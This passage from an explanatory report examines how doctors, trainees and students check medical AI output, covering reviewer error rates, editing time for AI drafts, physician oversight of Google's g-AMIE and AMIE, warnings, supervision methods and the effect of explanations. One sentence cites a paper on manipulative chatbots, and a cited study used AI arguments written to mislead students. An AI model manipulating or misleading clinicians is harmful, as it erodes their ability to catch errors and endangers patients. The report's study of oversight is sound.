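| 5% | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1.1 | 6.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 5.6 | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 56 | 0.1% |

Without review, the model that errs 1% of the time lets through 100 errors a day, half as many as the 5% model does with 42 shifts of review. A hospital that can afford only one of the two should therefore probably buy the better model. Whether it should also pay for review depends on how serious the remaining errors are. Spending 56 hours to stop a fatal overdose is easy to justify, but few hospitals would spend that long to fix a misleading sentence in a referral letter.

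Better models may not reduce the total workload, because people give them more to do. If the group switches to the 1% model and then uses it five times as much, it is back to 500 errors a day, and reading everything takes 208 shifts.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The table is based on reviewers catching 60% of errors however rare the errors are, which is probably too generous. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed targets, found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour. A specialist who has approved 200 sound discharge summaries in a row is probably also more likely to miss an error in the next one.

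Even a fully attentive reviewer will object less often if the model is usually right. A specialist with a d′ of 2 would be far better at spotting errors than the medical students and trainees in the experiments described earlier. If she minded missing an error exactly as much as rejecting a right answer, and half of the answers were wrong, she would catch 84% of the errors at her best threshold, according to the standard formula. If only 5% were wrong, her best threshold would let her catch just 32%, even though her skill was the same. She would still be 96% accurate overall, because she would reject fewer than 1% of the right answers.

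The same formula can be applied to the weaker reviewer, whose d′ is 0.38. If 5% of answers are wrong and she considers a missed error as bad as a needless rejection, she would be most accurate if she approved almost everything. Rejecting more answers makes sense only if a missed error does much more harm than a needless rejection. If it does 19 times as much harm, her best policy is to reject about 58% of the wrong answers and 42% of the right ones, which again produces thousands of false alarms.

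A hospital planning a review service should therefore test its reviewers at roughly the error rate they will meet in practice, although the test would need a very large number of outputs to include enough errors.

### When fixing a draft takes as long as writing one

Two minutes is a guess, and the real time depends on the task. Replies to patients are a good test because doctors write many of them. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages. That is 36 seconds per message, so spending two minutes checking an AI draft of each reply would more than triple that time.

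In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine eye surgeons in India as they answered common questions about cataract surgery. They were experts, with nearly 12 years of experience on average and at least ten cataract operations a week. They answered some questions from scratch, some by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and some by typing instructions for GPT-4o to revise its own draft.

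The surgeons took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds to edit a draft directly. Editing was faster mainly because they left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged. The drafts they did change took 50 seconds, about as long as writing an answer. When they revised through instructions instead, the drafts they changed took 85 seconds.

By these averages, the surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. The drafts were perhaps 60 words long, so that was enough time to read one through and not much more. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he let through a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another called the drafts a "maze of information" and said it was not trivial to read eight lines and decide what to add or delete.

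Yet other surgeons in the study, who rated the answers without knowing how they had been written, found those based on drafts more accurate, more complete and safer than those written from scratch. They gave 14 harmful ratings to answers written from scratch and 7 to directly edited drafts. For routine questions, a decent draft, quickly reviewed, may serve patients better than a busy doctor's own one-line reply. But Sharma and colleagues planted no errors, so the study doesn't show how many serious mistakes a doctor would catch in a 21-second reading.

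The savings look smaller in other work. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a study at New York University in which AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing the drafts might cancel out that gain.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing LLM drafts would need, but did not time it. Clinicians wrote careful replies to real patient messages, and the researchers compared these with the LLM drafts. They counted anything in a draft that did not match the clinician's reply as text to delete, and anything missing from the draft as text to add. In one set of 300 messages, three small models that hospitals can run on their own computers did very badly without special training. On average, only 7% of a draft matched the clinician's reply,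 so a doctor who insisted on her own version would have deleted nearly all of it. The draft covered only 26% of what the clinician had written.

Few doctors would insist that a draft match the reply they would have written. A different draft can still be good, and a colleague's reply would differ too. When Seegmiller and colleagues compared only the broad themes, such as explaining a test result or asking about medication, the drafts covered 74% of the themes in the clinicians' replies. The detailed measure therefore gives something like an upper limit on how much editing the drafts need.

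The models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information, which matters more than the wording. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives an example from the same project. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Because the draft contained no false statement to delete, the physician could improve it only by thinking about the patient as if there were no draft.

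Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that doctors will benefit substantially only if they need to edit less than 30% of a draft, and that a draft needing 75% of its text changed may take longer than starting again. The team's method of training models on clinicians' preferences reduced estimated editing by 26%. The researchers have not yet measured how much time doctors spend editing.

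### How physicians supervise other clinicians

Physicians already take responsibility for work they have not done themselves. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat patients. Physician assistants, called physician associates in Britain, do similar work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of organising their relationship with physicians. Some of these clinicians practise independently under their own professional board, usually within a narrower scope than a physician's. Others have a written agreement with a physician that sets out what they can do and may include audits of their prescriptions or patient charts. Under direct supervision, the physician delegates particular tasks and monitors the work more closely.

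Supervision rules vary between countries, US states and employers, and no method is standard. But the first two arrangements show that medicine can tolerate much work that no physician has read. A hospital might similarly let an LLM handle a limited set of tasks and have a physician approve only certain decisions.

The comparison with nurse practitioners has limits, though. A nurse practitioner has passed exams, can lose her licence, and can phone the physician when a case worries her, whereas an LLM has no licence to lose and may give no sign of doubt. A physician who supervises two nurse practitioners might also be responsible for only 40 or 50 patients a day, while one LLM can produce thousands of outputs in that time.

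### A chatbot that withholds its advice

Vedadi and colleagues built a system modeled on the written agreement. The system, g-AMIE, is a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. It interviews the patient by text about symptoms, past illnesses and medication, forms a provisional list of diagnoses, and asks further questions to narrow the list. But it does not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend a treatment. A separate AI component screens every reply and rewrites any that contains advice meant for that patient.

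At the end of the interview, g-AMIE summarises the patient's answers and invites corrections. It then drafts a message to the patient and writes a note for a physician in the standard SOAP format, which has sections for what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment), and next steps (plan). The physician reads the note and the draft message alongside the full transcript, and can edit both before sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. This is asynchronous oversight, in which the physician reviews the model's work after it has finished and before the patient receives any advice, so she doesn't have to be free at the same time as the patient.

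To test the system, the researchers commissioned 60 scenarios for actors trained to play patients. British guidance expects physician associates to manage only half of the conditions on their own. The actors played each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. One comparison group had 20 physicians, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Both worked by text and under the same ban on giving advice.

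Twenty primary care physicians with a median of 12 years in practice then reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had conducted the interview. Another 19 physicians rated the results, and software scored the accuracy of the diagnoses.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
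| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

g-AMIE came out ahead on most measures, and the reviewing physicians preferred working with it to working with the early-career physicians. As a test of whether a chatbot can prepare a case for an absent physician, this is an impressive result.

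It is less impressive as a test of the physician's check. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in about 13. Their edits to the human clinicians' notes helped more often. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this may partly be regression towards the mean, because a very good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than to get better. The raters also thought the reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

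The reviewing physicians did better with fabrications. In the researchers' reading of the edits, the physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE or a human clinician had made up or misremembered. They had the transcript on the same screen, so this result fits the earlier suggestion that people with the source in front of them can catch invented facts more easily than wrong conclusions. Many of their other edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes.

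Some of the apparent mistakes may be differences of opinion. For example, a reviewer might add an urgent referral to protect the patient, and a rater with a different clinic in mind might consider it excessive. The reviewers also had no special training and only two options, sending a message or asking for a follow-up. In interviews, they complained that they could not easily contact the patient or arrange more urgent care.

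### How much time the physician saves

Reviewing one of g-AMIE's cases took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a consultation by text. If that held in practice, a physician could see about two-thirds more patients in the same hours. This would be a large gain for a clinic with a long waiting list, but one physician still could not come close to overseeing a system that talks to thousands of people a day.

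The 40% figure is also uncertain. The consultation times come from an earlier study of AMIE, in which different physicians typed to patients. Most doctors talk to patients, which is usually faster, so the saving over an ordinary appointment may be smaller. g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. Several physicians found the reviewing hard work.

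The study also had no group of experienced physicians who handled the whole consultation themselves, so it can't show whether patients do better with g-AMIE and a reviewer than with the reviewer alone. It used actors with scripted illnesses, who are easier to interview than many real patients. The comparison clinicians were also doing an unfamiliar job. Physicians learn to connect questions with possible diagnoses and to discuss both with the patient, so the ban on advice may have hurt their performance more than g-AMIE's. Google's parent company paid for the study, and nearly all the researchers work for Google.

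### What happened with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary.

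A physician watched every chat live by video link and could stop it if the patient was at risk. No chat had to be stopped, but three times the physician added something, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Eight weeks later, the researchers compared AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses with the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The right diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on the list in 90% of cases and at the top in 56%. Physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its treatment plans about as safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

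This is encouraging evidence about the chatbot, but we can learn little from it about whether review saves time. A physician watched each chat and another clinician saw the patient afterwards, so the study used more expert time than ordinary care. Expert time also limits Alan Health, a French service that Vedadi and colleagues describe. A general practitioner must rate every reply from its chatbot within 15 minutes, so the service can grow only as fast as it can find doctors.

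The Boston study revealed a practical weakness in asynchronous review. In 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned about their appointments, they reported that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. Staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, so some of this was a delivery problem that better software could fix. But some clinicians also disliked getting the material outside the time they set aside for preparation, because they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once. Clinicians in Boston still had to see the patient before deciding anything, but under g-AMIE's arrangement the physician's reading would be the only human check before advice went out.

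### Supervisors who check trainees and their AI

The Boston practice also shows how AI can complicate the supervision of junior doctors. Nurse practitioners there work without direct oversight, but an attending physician had to oversee the final plan for any patient a resident saw. Residents could discuss a case with any of several attendings, so the researchers sent the transcript to the resident and not to the attending. The attending then oversaw a plan that AMIE might have influenced, without having seen what AMIE wrote. In more than half of the surveys from clinicians who had read the material, they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did at the appointment.

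Supervisors can ask the trainee what the chatbot suggested, but that takes time. Suppose an attending oversees three residents who each see 12 patients a day, and she spends two extra minutes per patient reviewing the chatbot's contribution. That adds 72 minutes to her day, not counting the time she spends on corrections.

Educators already complain of a similar burden with trainees' written work. General practice trainees in Britain write reflections on their cases, which a supervisor has to sign off. *AI detection in GP training*, by Elston, Jones and colleagues, describes a supervisor who suspects that AI wrote one. She must decide whether to challenge the trainee when she also has a full clinic, a long list of documents to process and perhaps a home visit left over from yesterday. Detection software is unreliable, and Microsoft Word can insert "AI generated content may be incorrect" under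 a figure even if the document's author never deliberately used AI. If the supervisor trusts such a clue too readily, she may accuse an honest trainee, which would itself be automation bias.

This opinion piece concerns essays, and a faked reflection does not directly endanger a patient. But supervisors use reflections and case discussions to judge whether a trainee reasons safely. A resident who repeats a chatbot's sound explanation can appear to understand a case she could not have worked out alone. The attending may then decide she needs less supervision and check her next plan less closely.

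## Whether warnings and teaching make better checkers

A hospital short of specialists has to leave much of the checking to residents and students, so it would help if they could get better at it in less time than specialist training takes. The cheapest approach is to put a one-line warning under the chatbot's answer. Courses, practice cases and closer supervision cost more, and most research on them has measured what students know or think about AI rather than how many errors they catch.

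### A line of text under the answer

Kıyak and colleagues tested whether the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." changes what medical students do. They gave 186 fourth-year students three vignettes (short written patient cases), each written to fit two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the student saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could then switch. A randomly chosen group saw the warning prominently displayed with the feedback.

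Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The paper's title says that such warnings "fail", but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the switching rate.

Kıyak and colleagues also report the "weight of advice", a standard measure in research on how people use advisers. It is the fraction of the distance from the first answer to the advice that a person moves:

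weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a blood clot at 10%, a chatbot puts it at 50%, and she revises her estimate to 20%. She has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points between her first estimate and the chatbot's, so her weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she ignored the chatbot and 1 if she adopted its estimate.

The students' average was 0.15, half the 0.30 that a meta-analysis had found in earlier experiments. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students gave ChatGPT's advice too little weight, and that its credibility was already near a "behavioural floor". A warning can do little to reduce trust that is already low.

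The comparison with 0.30 is shaky because a student choosing between two diagnoses can't move partway toward the advice. Each decision scores 0 or 1, so the average is the share of decisions in which students switched. (The reported standard deviation of 0.36 is what 15% ones and 85% zeros would give.) In experiments on advice, people usually give numbers, which they can adjust slightly in response to the advice. One of these students might have become much less sure of her diagnosis and still have scored 0. Each case also fitted both diagnoses, so it is hard to say that students who kept their first choice gave the advice too little weight.

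The floor may still be real. A good test would be to show the warning to people who readily follow a chatbot, such as the students in Teng's trial. Another possible explanation is that the warning uses ChatGPT's standard wording, which students who have seen it hundreds of times may no longer notice.

A warning applies equally to every answer, so even an effective one can change only how readily a reader objects, not how well she tells right answers from wrong ones (her d′), unless it also prompts her to look something up or think harder. The trial gives a faint hint that the warning did so. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not, though the difference could be due to chance.

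### A lecture and a practice case

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave a short course to second-year students who had not yet started hospital placements. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted the chatbot, ranked them again, and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

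After using the chatbot, 65 of the 185 students ranked the diagnoses more accurately, 26 ranked them less accurately, and 94 were as accurate as before. The weakest students improved most, as in several of the trials with doctors. But more than a quarter of the students whose accuracy changed got worse, even though they had attended a lecture on AI's limitations shortly before.

Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, because those whose rankings improved and those whose rankings got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. These ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion, since a student who changed her ranking because of the chatbot was right to call it influential, and students were not asked whether the influence was good. The 26 students whose rankings got worse are stronger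 evidence of automation bias, although a ranking can also get worse when a chatbot accurately mentions a rare disease and the student moves it too far up the list.

Since every student heard the lecture, the exercise can't show whether it helped. Without it, the number of students who got worse might have been higher or lower than 26. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such coursework with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion. The discussion may be the most useful part, because the 26 students could find out then that the chatbot had misled them.

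### A year of supervised use

*AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is the year-long survey, mentioned earlier, of 372 supervised students on hospital placements in China. The students filled in questionnaires at the start, after six months and after a year about how much they used the tools, how well they understood AI, and how critically they thought about medical problems.

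All three scores rose. Students who used the tools more at the start also tended to report better critical thinking a year later than their earlier scores would predict. A student whose initial use was one standard deviation above average ended up about 0.24 standard deviations higher in critical thinking, or roughly 0.15 points on a scale where the average student gained 0.55. Yang and colleagues attribute 38% of this association to better AI literacy, but their estimates (0.142 out of 0.237) give 60%.

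The association was stronger among students with more experience of technology, and among those who wanted to master the subject rather than get good results. Yang and colleagues think students who mainly want the correct diagnosis may accept the AI's output to reach it quickly. They suggest that examiners ask students to name the disease and justify accepting or rejecting the AI's suggestion.

All of these outcomes are self-reported, and a conscientious student might both use the tools more and rate herself more highly. Yang and colleagues call for objective measures of performance. They also treat supervision as essential, but every student had it, so there is no way to tell how much it contributed. The tools also differed from typical chatbots. According to Ong and colleagues, they included software for reading medical images and decision support built into patient records.

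In the randomised trial *Enhancing self-directed learning with custom GPT AI facilitation among medical students*, students who studied with LearnGuide, a customised version of ChatGPT, improved by about 7 points on the Cornell Critical Thinking Test after 12 weeks and still had the gain two weeks later. Because the trial tested students, it is better evidence that AI can support learning, but the Cornell test measures general reasoning, not medical knowledge.

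These studies show gains in students' beliefs about themselves and in general reasoning, but neither is the same as catching errors. Knowing more about AI does not guarantee that someone will catch errors either. Flawed suggestions apparently still misled the physicians with 20 hours of AI training described by NEJM Clinician. The final-year students at Imperial credited pathology and case-based teaching.

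### Going through a case with DEFT-AI

Supervisors already ask trainees to explain their reasoning. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, extends this practice to trainees who have consulted an AI. Its framework, DEFT-AI, adapts an older teaching method, DEFT (diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching), and ends with a recommendation about the trainee's future use of AI.

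*AI literate GP training*, a set of slides by Turner and Boeckx for British trainers of general practitioners, includes a case to try this on. A trainee presents a 58-year-old with fatigue and mentions that she "checked it on ChatGPT first". ChatGPT suggested anaemia, an underactive thyroid and depression. The audience must decide what the supervisor should ask. Suppose the patient is a man who has also lost weight, and the trainee favours anaemia because he looks pale.

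**Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks what the trainee thought was wrong before she opened ChatGPT, and how she had summed up the problem. He then asks "What prompts did you use?" and how the AI's suggestion changed her approach, two of the questions listed in Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*. She had typed only the patient's age and "fatigue", so ChatGPT had no information about the weight loss.

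In the next step, evidence, the supervisor asks what supports each diagnosis, what counts against it, and whether guidelines agree. He also asks how she thinks ChatGPT arrived at its list and how she checked it. She says a blood test showed low iron and she plans to prescribe iron tablets. According to *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the article, the supervisor may also ask her to present a case without AI to see how well she reasons alone.

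**Feedback.** The trainee first says what she might have missed. With some prompting, she realises that she never asked why the man was short of iron. In a man of 58, the cause may be slow bleeding from bowel cancer. The supervisor then gives his view of her reasoning and of how she used the chatbot.

**Teaching.** The supervisor explains how to investigate low iron and how to describe a patient more fully to a chatbot. Abdulnour and colleagues also want supervisors to teach two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" divides the work with the AI and keeps the critical decisions, while a "cyborg" works with the AI throughout, refining its output step by step. They recommend the centaur approach for risky or uncertain tasks, so this trainee should work out the possible diagnoses herself, but she could use the cyborg approach for a routine letter.

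Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, suggest that the supervisor decide whether the trainee should keep using AI for such cases, what she should change, and whether she needs direct or indirect supervision when she uses it.

Nothing ChatGPT suggests in this example is false. The patient gets the right investigation because the supervisor knows that low iron needs an explanation. The conversation is a good way to apply an expert's knowledge to a trainee's plan, but the trainee may still miss a similar gap when she is alone.

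The conversation also depends on the trainee's memory and candour. After reading a list of three diagnoses, she may forget what she thought beforehand, or believe she had all three in mind. Turner and Boeckx therefore tell trainees to think first, use AI second and verify third. The supervisor may also not know that the trainee used AI. In one regional pilot that Turner and Boeckx cite, more than 60% of trainees already used general-purpose AI informally without their trainers' knowledge. General practice trainees in Britain do not currently have to declare such use.

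### What a test of the teaching would need

No trial of DEFT-AI appears to have been published. AAAAI (2026), the American society of allergy specialists, already recommends DEFT-AI for supervising fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty). That may be reasonable, since asking trainees to explain their reasoning is unlikely to do harm. But nobody knows whether it helps them catch more errors, or whether it works better than the same amount of ordinary clinical teaching.

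Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, propose exercises that could help show whether teaching makes trainees better checkers. Trainees would see a simulated patient while software drafts the note, then correct a draft in which teachers have planted errors. DEFT-AI would structure the discussion afterwards. Later exercises would use notes whose facts are all correct but whose emphasis is wrong. Trainees would also rate how thoroughly they had checked and compare that rating with the number of errors they found. Raka and colleagues write that no study has yet measured whether trainees catch the errors in AI-drafted notes they sign.

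For the basic exercise, they would score how many errors trainees find and how accurately they correct them. Trainees could also raise this score just by being more suspicious, which is the weakness Peh and colleagues pointed out. If a course led the Chinese trainees to reject 50% of wrong answers instead of 26%, but made them no better at telling right from wrong, signal detection theory predicts that they would also reject about 33% of right answers instead of 14%. Teachers therefore also need to count the correct statements trainees change or reject, and compare these trainees with others who did not take the course.

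Few medical schools are close to running such a test. Raka and colleagues reviewed public materials from 25 well-funded American schools in May 2026 and found that two had formally built AI into the core curriculum. None of the curricula they identified explicitly covered note-taking software.

### Who knows enough to teach it

Many supervisors would be teaching something they have never learned. According to *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education*, most clinicians trained before AI was in use and say they have limited confidence supervising reasoning that involves it. Junior doctors have often used chatbots more than their seniors have, so it might seem natural to let them do the teaching.

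A 2024 study by Katherine Kellogg and colleagues gives some reason for caution. MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024) describes it as a joint project with the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. In mid-2023 the researchers interviewed 78 junior consultants who had just used GPT-4 on a business problem in an experiment, and asked how they would deal with managers' worries about the risks. The juniors' tactics "ran counter to" what experts in the technology recommended at the time, according to VentureBeat's *Harvard, MIT and Wharton research reveals pitfalls of relying on junior staff*.

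Kellogg and colleagues call these "novice AI risk mitigation tactics" and trace them to a shallow understanding of the technology. Most of the measures they prefer change the system or the organisation instead of relying on individual users. Warwick Business School, where one of the researchers works, lists several, including a shared library of effective prompts, a way to report incidents, and work with developers to flag misleading outputs for correction.

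The study is a limited guide for hospitals. It recorded what juniors recommended, not what happened when anyone followed their advice, and the recommendations were judged against expert opinion from 2023. The participants were consultants with no technical training in AI, and experience with chatbots was much rarer then. The results show that people can use a tool comfortably without knowing how it fails, but not that senior staff know any better.

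In medicine, though, a supervisor can help a good deal without being an expert on AI. Turner and Boeckx tell trainers that they do not need to understand how language models work, and that they should use the skills they already have and notice when a trainee's reasoning seems "borrowed rather than owned". Chang and Day suggest that supervisors admit what they don't know and learn alongside the trainee. This advice seems right for wrong conclusions, which take medical knowledge to catch. It is less convincing for errors typical of the software, such as a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because a supervisor who has never seen the problem will not think to warn anyone about it.

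### Whether novices would still become experts

Today's specialists learned by working through cases without AI. If their successors let a chatbot do that work, fewer people may eventually be able to tell when it is wrong. Abdulnour and colleagues divide the danger into "deskilling" (losing a skill), "never-skilling" (failing to develop it) and "mis-skilling" (learning the AI's mistakes). Chang and Day compare the first two to satellite navigation, which can make drivers forget the roads or never learn them.

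Never-skilling is the most serious of these for the supply of future checkers. Tran and colleagues point out that trainees develop judgement through effort and their own mistakes. A trainee who reads the chatbot's answer first skips most of that effort, and may not notice because the answer makes sense to her. Raka and colleagues apply the same reasoning to clinical notes. A resident who writes one has to decide what matters and how the findings fit together, while a resident given a fluent draft is tempted to accept someone else's decisions. They cite the "generation effect", the psychological finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they review it.

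Residents also have a strong incentive to let software write their notes. Raka and colleagues cite a study of five academic health centres in which clinicians who adopted note-taking software saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, but residents saved 94 minutes.

Direct evidence of never-skilling is lacking. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) raises the concern but acknowledges that the studies it cites do not show that AI causes a decline in reasoning. Among those studies, Ejaz and colleagues found that more frequent users of AI reported slightly weaker critical thinking, while Yang and colleagues found that students who used it more reported stronger critical thinking. Both results are correlations based on self-reports, so neither deserves much weight. The paper also cites two systematic reviews. One found very low-certainty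 evidence that teaching with AI may improve critical thinking and clinical reasoning. The other found null, mixed and negative results, particularly when students used AI without structured guidance.

*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* takes the optimistic view that clinicians reinforce their own diagnostic reasoning when they have to review, confirm or override each AI suggestion. Ong and colleagues recall that people once feared calculators would ruin children's mathematics, but schools adapted. They consider the comparison imperfect because AI is moving into the judgement and interpretation central to a doctor's expertise.

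*AI-assisted vs. textbook-based vs. blended learning for acute abdomen diagnosis*, a study of emergency interns, gives some support to the view that teaching helps. Interns who learned with both AI and textbooks missed 6.7% of diagnoses, compared with about 14% for those who used only one of the two. The textbook group had the highest rate of wrong diagnoses, at 13.3%, and the AI group had the lowest, at 3.3%. However, the study was retrospective and did not assign interns to groups at random. The paper also describes the AI group's decisions as "AI-assisted", so those interns may have been using AI when they made their diagnoses. The AI group asked for a consultation in 20% of cases, compared with 27% for the other groups, which could reflect either competence or misplaced confidence.

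The optimistic reply also depends on residents getting feedback. A resident who overrides a chatbot learns from doing so only if she later finds out whether she was right, and one who approves a wrong plan may have handed the patient over to another team before the harm appears. Without feedback, reviewing a thousand suggestions could just make her faster at approving them. A supervisor who goes through cases with her can give her this feedback, but that takes the expert time that hospitals hoped to save.

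A proper test would follow residents for years, have some start using AI early and others late, and then examine all of them without it. In the meantime, Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez want students to work out and justify a diagnosis before consulting an AI. Raka and colleagues want early training to consist mostly of unaided writing, followed by regular "AI-off" exercises throughout residency. Residents would lose some of the 94 minutes to these exercises. But if schools scored them the same way every year, they would also learn whether successive groups of residents were getting worse at working alone.

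## How explanations, citations and the order of presentation affect checking

Teaching takes months and depends on busy supervisors, but a software update can change what a chatbot shows a doctor and when she sees it. Designers can add reasons to the answer, link it to sources, or hide it until she has recorded her own. All of these can help her notice an error, but each has had the opposite effect in some experiments.

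### When the reasons are quick to check

A doctor who sees only a diagnosis has to work out her own to check it. If the chatbot also gives its reasons, she has smaller claims to check, some of which she can test quickly. For example, a chatbot might diagnose a brain abscess because the scan shows a bright ring around a dark centre. A radiologist can find the ring in seconds and knows that some tumours look the same. A student can find the ring too, but if she has never heard of those tumours, she may take the ring as proof of an abscess.

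*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of explanation on 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience. They all diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and CT or MRI scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or "chain-of-thought" reasoning, which works through the findings step by step before naming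 a diagnosis.

| | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists agreed with a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists agreed with a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges show separate results for cases with sound and faulty explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain answer, though this advantage was no longer clear after adjusting for differences in their backgrounds.

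Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The experiment supports this in comparison with the list, but gives little evidence that reasons make a specialist better at catching errors than a bare answer does. Radiologists agreed with a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with a plain answer. The reasoning group's advantage over the plain-answer group seems to come mainly from accepting more right diagnoses, and from GPT-4 being right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right still favoured the reasoning, so the format probably did help.

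The list did worst, which is surprising because doctors learn to list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers see five options as a complete set and stop looking for others. They cite research on "fault trees", diagrams of the possible causes of a failure, in which people tend to overlook causes missing from the diagram.

The list format may be less harmful than the table suggests. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list but in four with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists working alone might also have made some of the same mistakes, but the researchers did not record their own first answers, so a radiologist who would have chosen the wrong diagnosis anyway counts as agreeing with the model. Still, the gap in the table is large. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital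 that chose a format by asking its doctors would not have learned that the list was a problem.

The pattern was similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field, and for generalists and subspecialists, but none of the participants was a novice.

### Why explanations misled laypeople and students

These radiologists did better with explanations, while laypeople and students in other experiments were more easily misled by them. The table compares what happened when the AI was wrong.

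| Study | Readers | Task | Explanation | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Name the disease from a case and a scan | The model's step-by-step reasoning | Agreed with it about as often as with a plain answer |
| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Name a skin disease | An LLM's justification of another model's answer | Accuracy hardly changed with any format |
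| Xu and colleagues | Laypeople | Tell a mole from a melanoma | The same kind of justification | Accuracy fell by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the answer alone |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | Choose a treatment | GPT-4o's explanation | Accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with the advice alone |
| Teng and colleagues | Medical students before their main placements | Answer exam questions | Arguments written to mislead | Accuracy was 12 points lower than with no explanation |

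These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Spitzer's main result pools right and wrong advice, and the model was right most of the time. Xu's laypeople also gained most from LLM explanations overall. When the AI was wrong, explanations gave the qualified doctors little or no extra protection and left laypeople and students worse off.

Readers' knowledge probably explains much of the remaining difference, since specialists know more that they can test an explanation against. A student who can't answer the question may need the same knowledge to check the explanation as to answer it, so checking saves her no effort. Laypeople may not even look for specific claims they can check. Zewe reports that laypeople in Xu's study found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

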